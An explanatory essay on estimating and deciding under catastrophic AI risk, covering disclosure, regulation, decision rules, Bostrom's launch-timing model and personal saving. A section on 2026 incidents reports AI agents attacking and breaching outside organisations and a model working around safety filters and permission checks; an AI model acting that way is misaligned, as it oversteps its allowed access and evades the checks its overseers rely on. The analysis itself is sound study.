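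Publishing a risk estimate could also create legal trouble for a developer. If a company estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that its AI would help somebody kill thousands of people, released it, and such an attack happened, the victims' lawyers would quote the estimate. Workshop participants proposed "safe harbour" rules, which would protect developers from some legal consequences if they disclosed a danger in good faith before they had a remedy. Jackson and colleagues give no example of a company that withheld an estimate for fear of liability, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

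Companies also have a better reason to keep some details private, since a precise account of how an attack could succeed might help an attacker. The participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. Under this approach, a company could still publish its overall estimate.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require risk assessments, but they leave most of the method to developers. Under the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, companies that sign must both model and estimate the risks from their most advanced AI, using "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on which ones qualify. This makes it hard to tell whether a developer that describes its scenarios only in words has done enough.

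California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks and their plans for reducing them. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, the law defines these as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this definition specifies the consequence but sets no limit on the probability. The consequence is also far less severe than an existential catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

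Developers have responded partly by explaining how their existing practices meet the new rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks covered by either the Californian or the European rules. These laws make it easier for outsiders to see what companies do, but they don't require a company to calculate a probability of catastrophe.

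Some researchers want numerical limits on risk. Behrens and Özcan point out that in nuclear power and other dangerous industries, governments commonly set an acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they stay within it. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network and want any result above the limit to trigger a response such as a pause or an audit.

If a regulator combined California's definition of harm with the American limit for reactors, a developer would have to show that its AI had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to more than 50 deaths. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 years of operation without such an event. The developer would need a risk model instead, and the regulator would have to decide how far to trust it.

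### Do the 2026 incidents supply failure data?

In 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. These incidents show how AI agents can reach systems that their developers meant to keep off limits, but it is difficult to calculate a failure rate from them.

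To calculate a breach rate, analysts need to know how many evaluations were run. Three breaches in 1,000 evaluations would be far more alarming than three in a million. Analysts also have to decide what counts as a single failure. The 700 agents could be counted as 700 failures or one, much as the three meltdowns at Fukushima could be counted as three accidents or one. Counting them as one is probably more accurate if the agents were working together on the same task. Incidents during hacking tests are also weak evidence of how often an AI would attack outside systems during office work, and the models involved will soon be out of date.

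Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of AI provides something closer to a rate. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or permission check, or did something similar. Anthropic says these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. An analyst could start an event tree with this figure, but would still have to estimate the chance that one of these actions leads to disaster.

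Suppose that a model gives a billion responses a year and that 0.01% of them, or 100,000, involve such an action. To keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, the chance that any one of these actions causes a catastrophe would have to be below:

(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 100,000 = 1 in a billion

No company could establish a number that small by counting minor incidents.

The incidents are more useful for finding routes to disaster that analysts had missed or thought unlikely. For example, a badly configured test environment can disable a barrier for every AI that uses it, which makes it a shared cause of failure. The incidents were also enough to change Anthropic's rating from "very low" to "low".

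Better records would help. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, set up because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator. Workshop participants wanted a similar independent body for AI. To calculate incident rates, it would need figures on how much people use each AI as well as reports of what went wrong.

### The case for capability thresholds

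Many of the workshop participants' doubts about risk models support the developers' current approach. Participants were sceptical of adding detail to a model when the data is poor, because it may give a "false sense of accuracy". An official may trust "0.37%" more than "low", even if an analyst got the figure by multiplying five guesses. A precise figure could also make the decision to release a dangerous system look scientifically justified.

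Companies can also act on capability thresholds sooner. A developer can test a model and restrict it the same week, even if the test is inconclusive, without waiting for experts to agree on how many terrorists might use it. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed its lower threshold for weapons, but applies the safeguards anyway. Once they are in place, it matters less whether the model has crossed the threshold. Aviation's ban on designs in which a single fault could be catastrophic is similar.

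This is a good argument for using capability thresholds, but a weaker one for using them alone. A company can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to judge whether those safeguards are enough. Thresholds also require tests that can still distinguish between models. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests have become too easy for its newest models, so the company is "going on vibes". Anthropic gives reasons for its judgement, including comparisons with its own researchers, but an outsider would find these harder to check than a test score.

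The danger of false precision is also a reason to give wide ranges rather than no numbers. An analyst who writes "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000" claims no more knowledge than one who writes "low", and the range is easier to dispute. The workshop participants thought analysts could at least estimate the order of magnitude by combining several weak sources of evidence.

How good a model has to be depends on its use. A regulator certifying that an AI is safe needs a cautious upper estimate of the risk, which current models can't reliably provide. A developer choosing between two safeguards may need only a ranking. Suppose that, according to one model, better monitoring would prevent $40 million of damage a year and stricter access rules $10 million, while according to another the figures are $4 million and $1 million. The estimates differ tenfold, but better monitoring prevents more damage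 in both, so it is the better choice if the two safeguards cost the same.

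## How should one decide when the probabilities are disputed?

People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree about what to do. Baum wrote in a summary of his 2020 paper for GCRI that quantifying a risk is arguably important only when it affects a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however small the risk is. Most precautions have some downside, though, so it helps to know how high the probability would have to be to justify them.

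### The break-even probability

Imagine a hospital that can keep offline copies of all its systems for $2 million a year. Without them, a cyber attack that shut down its network would cost $40 million, and with them it would cost nothing. If the chance of such an attack in a given year is *p*, not buying the copies costs *p* × $40 million on average. The two options are equally good when:

*p* = 2 ÷ 40 = 5%

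The break-even probability is 5%. If one consultant puts the chance at 8% and another at 30%, the hospital should buy the copies and needn't settle the argument. If their estimates are 1% and 20%, the disagreement matters, because only the second is above 5%.

The break-even point also depends on how well the precaution works. If the copies would prevent only half the loss, the break-even point rises to 10%, and the consultants who said 8% and 30% would no longer agree on whether to buy them.

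The same sum shows how much it is worth paying to find out more. Suppose the hospital thinks that 2% and 20% are equally likely to be the right figure. The average is 11%, so it would buy the copies for $2 million. If a study could reveal the right figure first, the hospital would skip the purchase at 2% and accept an average loss of $0.8 million. Its average cost would then be:

(0.50 × $0.8 million) + (0.50 × $2 million) = $1.4 million

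The study is therefore worth up to $600,000. A study that could only distinguish between 8% and 30% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the hospital would buy the copies at either figure. Much research on the probability of an AI catastrophe may have little value of this kind. The forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 expected that answering one of their best questions would narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point. A shift that small would change a choice only for someone whose estimate was already close to their break-even point.

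### One table, four rules

When the estimates do lie on both sides, a decision maker needs some rule for choosing. Take a government that must decide what to do about a new technology. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars:

| | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approve it | 100 | −200 |
| Allow a limited trial | 60 | −40 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 |

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. It works like expected value, except that utility measures how much an outcome matters to the decision maker, which may not be proportional to money. For simplicity, let the figures in the table already measure this. If the government puts the chance of danger at 10%, then:

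approve: (0.90 × 100) − (0.10 × 200) = 70

trial: (0.90 × 60) − (0.10 × 40) = 50

ban: 0

The government approves the technology. It would prefer the trial if the chance of danger were between 20% and 60%, and the ban if it were higher. The usual objection is that this rule requires a single probability even when nobody can justify one. Defenders reply that if a person's choices don't fit any consistent set of probabilities, a bookmaker can offer them a series of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money whatever happens. This is a good argument for consistency, but consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

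Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst cases here are −200, −40 and 0, so a government following maximin would ban the technology. The rule needs no probabilities, but the government would also have to ban the technology if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Maximin doesn't help if every option could end in extinction, and extinction is possible even without advanced AI. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends using maximin only under three conditions, based on those set out by John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because many people care a great deal about the medical advances it might bring.

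Minimax regret compares each result with the best one the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. If the technology turns out to be safe, a government that banned it has missed a gain of 100. If it turns out to be dangerous, a government that approved it is 200 worse off than if it had banned it. The largest possible regret is 200 for approval, 100 for the ban and 40 for the trial, so the government chooses the trial.

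Critics point out that adding an option nobody wants can change the decision. For example, a fourth option might be a huge defence programme that would lose 150 if the technology is safe but earn 100 if it is dangerous. This raises the best result in the dangerous case from 0 to 100, so the largest regret becomes 140 for the trial and stays at 100 for the ban. The government then switches from the trial to the ban, although it has no intention of choosing the defence programme. Defenders answer that regret depends on the opportunities a person passed up, so a new opportunity can reasonably change it. That seems fair as a description of regret, but it means that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the choice.

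The fourth rule allows for a range of probabilities. Suppose the government considers any probability of danger between 1% and 30% credible. It calculates each option's expected utility at the least favourable probability in that range, then chooses the option with the highest result. At 30%, approval scores 10, the trial 30 and the ban 0, so it chooses the trial. The difficulty is deciding where the range should end. The government would approve the technology if the range stopped at 15% and ban it if the range extended to 70%. Lohn's Belief and Plausibility could supply the two ends, but the range would be very wide for a poorly understood danger.

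Another objection is that the optimistic end of the range does not affect the choice. A common reply is to give both ends some weight. With equal weights, approval scores 53.5 and the trial 44.5, so the government approves the technology after all. But choosing the weights is hardly easier than choosing a probability.

### Looking for a plan that seldom fails

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems in which experts disagree about the model as well as the probabilities. They have used it for water planning in southern California, where nobody knows how much rain will fall in the coming decades. The analyst starts with a proposed plan and uses a computer to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common, such as low rainfall combined with slow progress on recycling. The planners revise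 the plan for those conditions and test it again. They often end up with a plan that starts cautiously and specifies in advance what evidence would make them change course.

In the technology example, the government might accept any option with an expected benefit above zero. Approval meets this standard if the chance of danger is below 33%, and the trial meets it if the chance is below 60%. The trial is therefore the more robust choice, though its expected benefit is 20 lower than approval's if the true chance is 10%. The government could also agree to end the trial early after a certain kind of accident.

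One objection is that the analyst has to decide which assumptions to test and what counts as failure. Another is that anyone who prefers a plan because it works in 900 of 1,000 computer runs is treating the runs as equally likely, which is a judgement about probability. Supporters reply that instead of counting runs, the analyst can report that a plan fails only if, say, rainfall drops by more than a fifth, and let the planners judge whether that is likely enough to worry about. This is a break-even test with several uncertain quantities instead of one. It is most useful when the computer model includes the main ways a plan could fail, which is much harder to ensure for advanced AI than for a water supply.

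### What catastrophe prevention is worth to a country

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is:

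1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk is constant, it comes to about 1.85% per decade. Since at least five billion of the world's nine billion people would die if it happened, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

American agencies generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, a programme that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9% for 340 million Americans would prevent 340,000 deaths on average and be worth $3.4 trillion. A programme costing $400 billion would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.012 percentage points. Possible measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, and stricter laboratory safety.

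This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley prefer it to the longtermist argument, which is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. They object that the longtermist argument would also justify extreme sacrifices now for a minuscule reduction in the risk, which voters would never accept. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk nearly as much. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to pay for things that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges to help civilisation recover.

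Ord's figure for AI is one person's judgement, and people might survive some of the existential catastrophes it covers, such as permanent disempowerment. But the conclusion doesn't depend on his figure. If we replace his 10% with 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, the total risk falls from 17% to about 8%, and the average American's risk over ten years is still about 0.5%. A bigger uncertainty is how much a programme would reduce the risk. We know fairly well how protective equipment would help in a pandemic, but much less about what spending would prevent an AI catastrophe.

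The economist Charles Jones did a similar calculation for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of national income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He also modelled spending that only partly works, and concluded that at least 1% of national income a year could be justified without counting future generations. The result depends on how effective the spending would be, and there is little evidence on that.

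### When the sum has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis can also break down. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result known as the "dismal theorem". The basic problem is that very large losses may not become unlikely fast enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 billion, and that each loss ten times as large is only five times less likely:

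| Loss | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 1 in 50 | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 250 | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,250 | $8 billion |

The values in the last column keep doubling, so the total is infinite if losses can grow without limit. If each tenfold loss were 20 times less likely, each value would be half the previous one, and the total would be $2 billion. Statisticians say that a distribution has a "fat tail" if probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

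Weitzman measured harm to people's welfare rather than monetary losses, which are limited. In a common economic model, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a person approaches complete destitution. He also argued that fat tails arise naturally when people have too little data to know how widely outcomes can vary. Together, these assumptions imply that society should pay almost anything to protect itself against the worst cases.

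William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The same assumptions imply that people should give up nearly all their income to avoid a tiny chance of a fatal asteroid impact, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the infinity disappears if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. A society might then be willing to pay more to avoid a danger with a thin tail than one with a fat tail.

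Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything on climate policy. He accepted that analysts could put a finite value on human survival, but warned that the answer would then depend heavily on that value. This is a serious problem for assessing existential risk, because the value depends on whose lives are counted. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the theorem's infinity doesn't arise for someone who counts only these people. Someone who also counts future generations could multiply the figure by a thousand or a billion, and no market or safety agency has a standard price for future lives.

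### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Some economists ask how much risk people should accept for the large benefits that advanced AI might bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good.

The best time to stop depends on how much people value becoming richer. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, as is commonly assumed, society should run the AI for about 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, but there would be a one in three chance that everybody died first. If each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of extinction of about 4%.

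Both answers use the same probability of extinction. They differ only in the assumed value of money to people who are already well off, and economists have considered both assumptions reasonable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports Jones's finding that the total risk worth accepting is much greater if AI can extend life as well as raise incomes.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

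Bostrom did much to make extinction a subject of serious study, often by stressing the value of future generations. In his 2026 working paper, he leaves them out and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it.

The average person has about 40 years left, based on a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

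(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

This version allows only two choices, launching now or never. Waiting might be better than either, because researchers could make the AI safer, although people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom therefore adds a rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months if the starting risk is 20%, and 9.4 years if it is 50%.

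His formula contains another break-even probability. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the danger declines. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

With progress of 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the result is 19%, whatever the starting risk. With progress of 50% a year, it is about 3%, because a short wait then reduces the risk a lot. With progress of 1% a year, it is 69%. People who agree about today's risk could therefore disagree about whether to wait. The published table mistakenly gives a delay of 14.3 years for a 95% risk with 1% progress. As a reader noticed, the formula gives 31.4.

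Other changes to the model also have large effects. Some people value a year of life less the further away it is. If they discount each future year by 3%, centuries of extra life lose most of their value. With a starting risk of 20% and, again, 10% progress, the best delay then rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once.

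Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up when developers have the finished system to study, and then slow down again. In most of these versions, the best plan is to wait a few months or years between building the system and releasing it. In another version, he adds safety tests, so developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests are another example of the value of information, and he stresses that they are useful only if somebody is willing to act on the results.

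### The objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model counts only the well-being of people alive today. Many people also want humanity to continue, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, because politicians may take the results as advice while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view.

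Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but he thought this view might form part of a better one. He noted that people who want their children to have long lives have a reason to favour delay, while people with elderly parents have a reason to favour speed. He also said that one can study how a choice would affect people without deciding who should make it. When a reader predicted that others would quote the results without the caveats, he agreed this was plausible.

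These replies are reasonable as a defence of a partial analysis, but less convincing as a defence of the paper's practical advice, which is to move quickly towards superintelligence and then be prepared to slow down before release. Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. But a policy for the whole world also affects people who aren't yet born, and he leaves the analysis that includes them for later.

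One LessWrong reader calculated that, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, someone who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect future generations should wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Some people would give future generations less weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that the danger of extinction calls for a special way of judging AI policy.

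The same reader pointed out that, by Bostrom's measure, a 97% risk of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The simple model measures only average life expectancy, not how fairly people share the gains and losses.

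Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence, although he accepts that this could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom answered that progress had been slow so far, but that less advanced AI might speed it up. A different reader worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which the model doesn't include.

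### How much the probability matters

The simple choice between launching now and never launching shows how far these assumptions can move the answer. The first two limits below are Bostrom's, and the others follow from making one change at a time to his 1,400-year case:

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Success gives everyone 1,400 years | 97% |
| Success gives everyone 60 years | 33% |
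| People discount future years by 3% | 44% |
| Only one person in 100 gets the longer life | 25% |
| For each person alive, humanity's future is worth another 100 lives of 1,400 years | 1% |

The sceptics and the concerned group ended their 2023 debate with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. These figures show roughly how large the dispute is, though they aren't estimates of the risk from launching a superintelligence today. Both are below the first four limits, so the two groups would make the same choice under any of those assumptions. Their disagreement would lead them to choose differently only under the last.

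## Should existential risk change how a person saves, has children or chooses where to live?

Most published estimates of existential risk justify only small changes to a person's savings, and moving house gives little protection against an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not within 15 years has reason to change much more. Even a precise probability would not settle the hardest questions about having children.

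### From a probability to a yearly risk

A forecast such as "25% by 2100" is hard to compare with ordinary dangers because it covers so many years. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe over *T* years, and the hazard rate stays constant, the yearly risk is:

−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*

There are 74 years between 2026 and 2100. In the 2023 debate on AI risk, the concerned group began with a median estimate of 25%, which gives:

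−ln(0.75) ÷ 74 = 0.288 ÷ 74 ≈ 0.0039

That is 0.39% a year, or about 3,900 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). The sceptics' 0.1% comes to 14 micromorts a year, roughly the risk of driving 5,000 kilometres.

Based on the figure in Bostrom's model, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a risk of about 700 micromorts a year from all ordinary causes. The sceptics' estimate would add 2% to that risk. The concerned group's estimate would raise the total to about 4,600, roughly the ordinary risk of an American man in his late forties. That is a serious danger, but people who face it still pay into pensions.

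The constant hazard rate is a simplification. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, so much of their 25% risk probably falls in the next two decades. If all of it fell between 2030 and 2045, the risk would be about 19,000 micromorts a year in that period and zero afterwards. For someone saving for a particular date, the timing of the risk can matter as much as the total.

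### How much less to save

Suppose somebody puts money away for 30 years. The chance that an existential catastrophe won't kill the owner first is (1 − *p*)^(30/*T*):

| Forecast | Micromorts a year | Chance of surviving 30 years | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by 2100 | 14 | 99.96% | 15.0% |
| 25% by 2100 | 3,900 | 89% | 13.6% |
| 10% by 2040 | 7,500 | 80% | 12.4% |
| 50% by 2040 | 49,500 | 23% | 3.8% |

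The last column comes from a simple model of a person who would save 15% of their income if there were no existential risk, and who gains equally from every doubling of spending. The ratio of their saving to their spending should be proportional to their chance of survival. If that chance is 89%, they should save $13.35 instead of $15 for every $85 they spend, or 13.6% of their income.

The estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group differed by a factor of 250, yet they change the saving rate by less than one and a half percentage points. Only the forecast of 50% by 2040 calls for a different way of life, and that result depends on the risk continuing at the same rate after 2040. If the danger ended then, the owner's chance of surviving would be 50% instead of 23%, and the best saving rate would be about 8%.

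Economists treat a risk of this kind as extra impatience. Most people value a benefit less if they have to wait for it. If somebody's impatience is *ρ* a year and the hazard rate is *μ*, a benefit *t* years away counts for:

*e*^(−*ρt*) × *e*^(−*μt*) = *e*^(−(*ρ* + *μ*)*t*)

An extinction risk of 0.39% a year therefore has the same effect on a plan as discounting the future by an extra 0.39 percentage points a year. The risk also lowers the effective cost of debt, because a borrower would make no repayments after extinction. At 0.39% a year, a 7% loan effectively costs 6.6%, which is still expensive. If the chance of extinction by 2040 is 50%, the same loan effectively costs about 2%.

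### Losing a job or becoming rich

Savings also matter to people who survive but whose income changes. If every doubling of spending is worth the same, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has half as much to spend. Suppose a saver expects one of four futures:

| Future | Chance | Value of an extra saved dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Much like today | 70% | 1 |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 |
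| Abundance, with ten times as much to spend | 10% | 0.1 |
| Lasting job loss, with a quarter as much to spend | 10% | 4 |

The average value is:

(0.70 × 1) + (0.10 × 0) + (0.10 × 0.1) + (0.10 × 4) = 1.11

This saver should save more than if AI didn't exist, despite a 10% chance of extinction. If losing the job only halved their spending, the average would be 0.91, and they should save a little less. A small change in how badly job loss would hurt can therefore affect how much they should save more than the risk of extinction does.

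*Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) describes anecdotal evidence that AI is leading some people near retirement to leave work earlier than planned, because they lose their jobs or don't want to learn a new technology. Retiring early requires saving more. Someone who works for 40 years and then lives for 20 on savings, with no interest and no state pension, has to save a third of their income to keep their spending steady. If they expect to stop working five years early, they have to save 42%.

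It is risky to rely on AI-created wealth instead of saving for retirement. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will create so much wealth that people won't need to save for retirement in a decade or two, but the economist Allison Schrager replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. Even if Musk is right about total wealth, it may not reach everybody. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over people's work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth at the time. In that world, people who expect powerful AI have a reason to save more now. Nobody knows whether wealth would be divided this way, but it might be.

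### Do people who fear catastrophe save less?

The best historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod reported that the threat had a large and statistically significant effect on Americans' private saving after 1945, though he did not consider his tests conclusive. The likely reason, given in his *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), is that people who expect a shorter future are less willing to postpone spending. But the Cold War happened only once, and many other influences on saving changed during it.

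Surveys of individuals avoid some of this difficulty. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. The more people feared nuclear war, the less likely they were to be saving, even after allowing for many differences in their circumstances and psychology. This is still only a correlation. People who are pessimistic about war may also be pessimistic about their own finances in ways a telephone survey misses.

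The evidence that people respond to changes in their own life expectancy is firmer. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A person who expects to die young may still save for their children, but extinction would remove that reason too, so someone who thought extinction equally likely might cut their saving further.

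Chow and colleagues also review the nuclear surveys. The 1990 result was that more fearful people saved less, but their draft reports the opposite, even though the correct result fits their argument better.

"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" argues that if enough people expected either extinction or very rapid growth, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term interest rates. In the simplest version of its model, the interest rate after inflation is 2% when the economy grows by 1% a year per person, and 31% when it grows by 30%. Extinction risk raises the rate by roughly the yearly chance of extinction. A 25% risk by 2100 would add only about 0.4 percentage points, which would be hard to notice among the other things that move interest rates. A 50% risk by 2040 would add about 5 points.

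In an earlier online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly mistaken. Low rates are good evidence that investors as a group don't expect the world to end by 2040, but poor evidence against a 25% risk of it ending by 2100.

More recent data is harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell most around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The basic theory predicts that rates would rise if people became more afraid of extinction.

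In one simple model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty such falls would total nearly three points, so investors would have had to start out very worried or very hopeful, or become so again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI might enrich people who save a lot or make government debt safer by improving public finances. So a saver can't infer the probability of extinction from the bond market.

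Some people have stopped saving because of AI. *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* (Tangermann) relays a report in *The Atlantic* about researchers, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect AI to end the world before they would retire. These cases don't show how many people act on such forecasts.

Worry about jobs appears to be much more common. In a national survey in December 2025, about 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* reports that these workers were roughly 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year. Economists would normally expect people who fear losing their income to save more. The Boston Fed's researchers suggest that some of these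 workers were already short of money. The survey also counted investing separately from saving, so workers who planned to move money from a bank account into shares might have said they would save less.

CBS News reported that contributions to American retirement accounts had fallen slightly and that a record share of workers were borrowing from them. A specialist it interviewed thought this might be a sign of financial strain. None of this suggests that fear of extinction has noticeably affected national saving yet.

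### Should Londoners have left in March 2022?

The best worked example of deciding where to live concerns nuclear war. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people wondered whether to leave large cities. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in public competitions, tried to answer this for London. Eight forecasters, five of them from the group, estimated the chance that a Londoner would die in a nuclear explosion in the next month.

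They multiplied four probabilities, much as engineers do in an event tree. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear weapons expert at the think tank New America, then went through the same steps and put the risk about 15 times higher:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO use nuclear weapons against each other within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
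| If so, well-informed residents fail to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people still in London who die | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death in the month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |
| Average loss for someone with 50 years to live | 10 hours | 160 hours |

The forecasters left out the highest and lowest estimates when they combined their figures. The rest ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts. The forecasters advised people not to leave, because the disruption and lost work would be worse than losing about ten hours of life.

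Scoblic objected mainly to the 18%, which implied that leaders could probably stop a nuclear war from spreading to London. Experts have argued about that since the Cold War began, so he thought even odds would be reasonable. He then went higher, partly because American military exercises tended to end in all-out war. The forecasters answered that uncertainty doesn't always mean 50%, since if a war could develop in four equally likely ways, each would have a 25% chance. Scoblic replied that the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities, because listing several kinds of limited war makes a limited war look more likely.

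The forecasters also believed that their readers would leave sooner than Scoblic expected, which accounted for a factor of about three in the difference between their estimates. Readers could judge how soon they would leave better than either side, because they knew whether they had a car, somewhere to go and a job they could do from there.

For many people the disagreement made no difference. Someone for whom a month away would be as bad as losing 200 hours of life should have stayed on either estimate, and someone who could work happily from a relative's house in the country might have left on either. It mattered who was right only for people who would find a month away as bad as losing between about 10 and 160 hours of life. Russia didn't attack London that month, but this hardly helps to show which estimate was better, because both put the chance of no attack above 99.9%.

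Scoblic worried that converting nuclear war into micromorts or lost hours "trivializes the apocalypse". He has a point, since the calculation counts only the resident's own death, not the deaths of friends or what life would be like afterwards for people who escape. But a person deciding whether to leave needs to compare the danger and the inconvenience on a common scale, and can add those losses to the calculation.

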